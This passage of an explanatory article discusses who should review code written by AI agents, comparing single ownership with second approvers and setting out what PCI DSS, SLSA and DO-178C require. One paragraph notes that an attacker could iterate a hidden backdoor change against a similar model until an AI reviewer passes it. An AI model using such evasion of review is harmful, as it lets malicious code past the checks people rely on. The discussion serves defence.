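It doesn't follow that a person has to read each change. Ronacher himself compares software with weaving. Once machines made the cloth, a bad piece was no longer one weaver's fault, and the factory replaced it. He says software companies might also move responsibility upwards, but he doesn't see how. A company could do this by accepting liability for its software and deciding how much of the code people should read, as a factory decides how many pieces of cloth to inspect.

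This works best when the company can replace the product or compensate the customer. If the shop charges the wrong delivery fee, it can refund the money, but no payment can make up for leaking a customer's address to a violent former partner. The more harm a change could do that money can't repair, the stronger Ronacher's case that a person should understand it before it goes live.

### One owner or two people?

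Many teams now rely on ownership. On the Claude Code team, where the author can be the only human involved in a change, the rule is "You land it, you own it", according to Wang and two colleagues. A post on the programming site threedots.tech states the rule in nearly the same words and applies it whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Its author had an agent build a feature that grew to 50,000 lines and seemed to work, but thought the risk of an outage was too great to ship it unread. For code that controls a program's appearance, the author often skips the reading as long as the result looks right and works.

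A single owner has a clear reason to be careful. When two people sign off on a change, each may assume that the other has read it. Suppose an owner working alone catches 60 percent of the faults, and a second reader would catch 40 percent of the rest, for a total of 76 percent. If the owner relaxes and catches only 30 percent, they catch 58 percent together, slightly fewer than the careful owner alone. But authors may instead take more care when they expect a colleague to read their code. Nobody has measured which effect is larger with agents' code.

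Owning code means little without time to understand it. At the pace recorded by He and colleagues, a developer opens more than 500 pull requests a year. Nobody can remember that many changes in detail, and an owner who hasn't read them can only take the blame. Owners also go on holiday and change jobs, so their code passes to someone else, who may know even less about it. A manager who wants real ownership has to let owners refuse or delay changes they don't understand, even if fewer changes get merged.

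A second approver can also stop a deliberate attack, which no owner can do alone. If a dishonest employee adds a hidden way into the payment system, or a thief uses an employee's account to do it, the ownership rule only provides someone to blame afterwards. If a second approval is required, the attacker also has to deceive or recruit another person. An AI reviewer adds some protection, but the attacker can try many versions of the change on a similar model until one gets through. Where a single malicious change could do great harm, a second human approver is worth keeping even if they rarely find ordinary bugs.

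### What three standards require

In some industries, a standard or a contract requires companies to have a separate check, but standards differ on whether a person has to do it.

PCI DSS is the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires a review of custom software before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both, so an AI reviewer can do it. If people do it, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the result. The standard separately requires documented approval by "authorized parties" for changes to live systems, and a separation of roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A company that wanted an agent to give that approval as well would have to convince its assessor, so it is safer to have a person give it.

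SLSA is a set of security levels for how organisations produce software. In version 1.2, the highest level for source code requires two trusted persons, defined as humans, to agree to every change to the protected code. An AI approval can't replace either of them. If a developer submits the change, one colleague has to approve it, but if an agent submits it under its own account, two people have to. The lower levels don't have this rule, so a company using SLSA can let agents approve changes if it doesn't claim the highest level.

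DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, requires some checks of the most critical code to be done by someone other than the developer, or by a tool that does an equivalent job. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the company must first qualify the tool by specifying what it does and showing that it does so reliably. An AI reviewer could in principle qualify, but this would be difficult for a language model because it can give different answers about the same code and its rate of missed faults is usually unknown. For now, a manufacturer would do better to use the model to look for problems and have an independent engineer carry out the required check.
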